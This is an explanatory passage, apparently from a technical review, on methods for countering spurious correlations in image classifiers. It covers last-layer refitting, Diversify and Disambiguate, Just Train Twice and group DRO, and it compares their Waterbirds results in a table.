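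Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Shah and colleagues' joined pictures, using networks without pretraining. The top half of each picture showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half was the core feature. When the halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst combination of halves. Refitting the last layer could still recover the core feature well if it was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves were mismatched in 1% of the training pictures, refitting recovered the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

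This fits the results on learning time, where a few exceptions were enough for a network to learn the core feature while still relying on the spurious one. It also implies that refitting would not help the Waterbirds networks that Qiu and colleagues trained from random weights, because those networks never learned to recognise the birds.

Refitting the final layer may fall short even when the earlier layers contain the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer of an ImageNet network on pictures without their normal texture. The network then classified 34% of pictures with conflicting shape and texture by shape, up from 21%. Training the whole network on pictures without their normal texture raised this to 81%, so the final weights accounted for only about a fifth of the 60-point difference.

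*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) raises a further doubt about what higher worst-group accuracy means. The task was to recognise malignant skin lesions, and the spurious feature was a patch in the picture. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but significantly lowered it on benign lesions without one. Part of the gain may have come from the new layer being more likely to label any lesion without a patch malignant, which would not require better use of the lesion itself.

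### Making two classifiers disagree

When both rules fit every training example, there are no minority examples to emphasise. Reweighting the examples leaves both rules with zero loss, so choosing between them requires information from outside the labelled data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, obtain this information in two stages.

The first stage trains a network with two heads, which are separate output layers on top of the same earlier layers. Both heads must fit the labelled pictures. The network also receives unlabelled pictures in which bird and background do not always match. A second term in the loss favours statistically independent answers on these pictures by penalising the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.

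Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of bird and background equally often. If both heads use the background, each prediction determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one head uses the background and the other uses the bird, they agree half of the time and the mutual information is zero. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because both heads could use the same feature and make opposite predictions on every unlabelled picture. The mutual information would then still be 1 bit. An optional third term keeps a head from making the same prediction for every unlabelled picture.

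In the second stage, the researchers labeled a few pictures on which the heads disagreed most and kept the head that got more of them right. They usually used 16 labels, though one was enough for the joined digits and vehicles. They could also choose a head without new labels, by checking which part of a training picture each head responded to.

On a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples, the chosen head reached 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. The better of two separately trained networks, picked using the same labels, reached only 36.0%. Changing the random seed therefore did not produce the missing rule, much as all of Teney and colleagues' networks relied on the digit. With 4 labels, the method also did better than refitting the last layer with 128.

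Lee and colleagues found that neither Just Train Twice nor group DRO did better than chance on the joined digits and vehicles when both features predicted the training labels equally well. Group DRO is Sagawa and colleagues' method of concentrating on whichever known group has the highest loss. The two-headed network scored above 75%. These results are good evidence that standard training can miss a rule that the same kind of network can learn, and that the labels alone are not enough for training to find it.

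However, the method does not make all features equally easy to learn. With four heads and Teney and colleagues' four-part pictures, the best head for each part reached an accuracy of 99.4% on digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs. A network could reach 68.7% on the photographs, but the best head stayed close to chance even though the loss favoured heads that used different features.

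### Outside information and newer comparisons

The methods differ in what they need beyond the labelled training data. The Waterbirds figures below give accuracy before and after each intervention on the combination of bird type and background where accuracy is lowest.

| Method | Outside information | Waterbirds result | In an exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling | None required, but known groups help with tuning | 70.8% to 80.5% | No help if the rules give the same outputs |
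| Just Train Twice | Group labels on some validation pictures | 72.6% to 86.7% | No minority examples to find |
| Last-layer refitting | A small balanced set with group labels | 74.9% to 92.9% | Works only if the network has the core feature |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | Unlabelled pictures with mismatches, and usually a few labels | 34.8% (two-network ensemble) to 82.4%, with no minority examples | Can work |

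These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers used different settings and, in the last row, different training data. When Puli and colleagues ran Just Train Twice themselves, it reached 71.7% on Waterbirds, 15 points below the original result.

*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) treats standard training, reweighting and resampling as special cases of one method and reports better results than earlier methods on six image and text benchmarks. It also finds that giving minority examples more than an equal share of each batch can help. This may be because equal shares only remove the spurious feature's advantage, whereas a larger minority share pushes the weight on that feature in the opposite direction, which would help undo what the network has already learned.

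More varied training data can help with spurious features that the data do not contain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on examples of many kinds of spurious correlation. As the number of kinds grew, the models became more accurate on kinds they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary pictures without a misleading cue. The paper suggests that the models may have learned new shortcuts. For example, they might reject the most obvious answer, which would succeed on misleading pictures and fail on ordinary ones.
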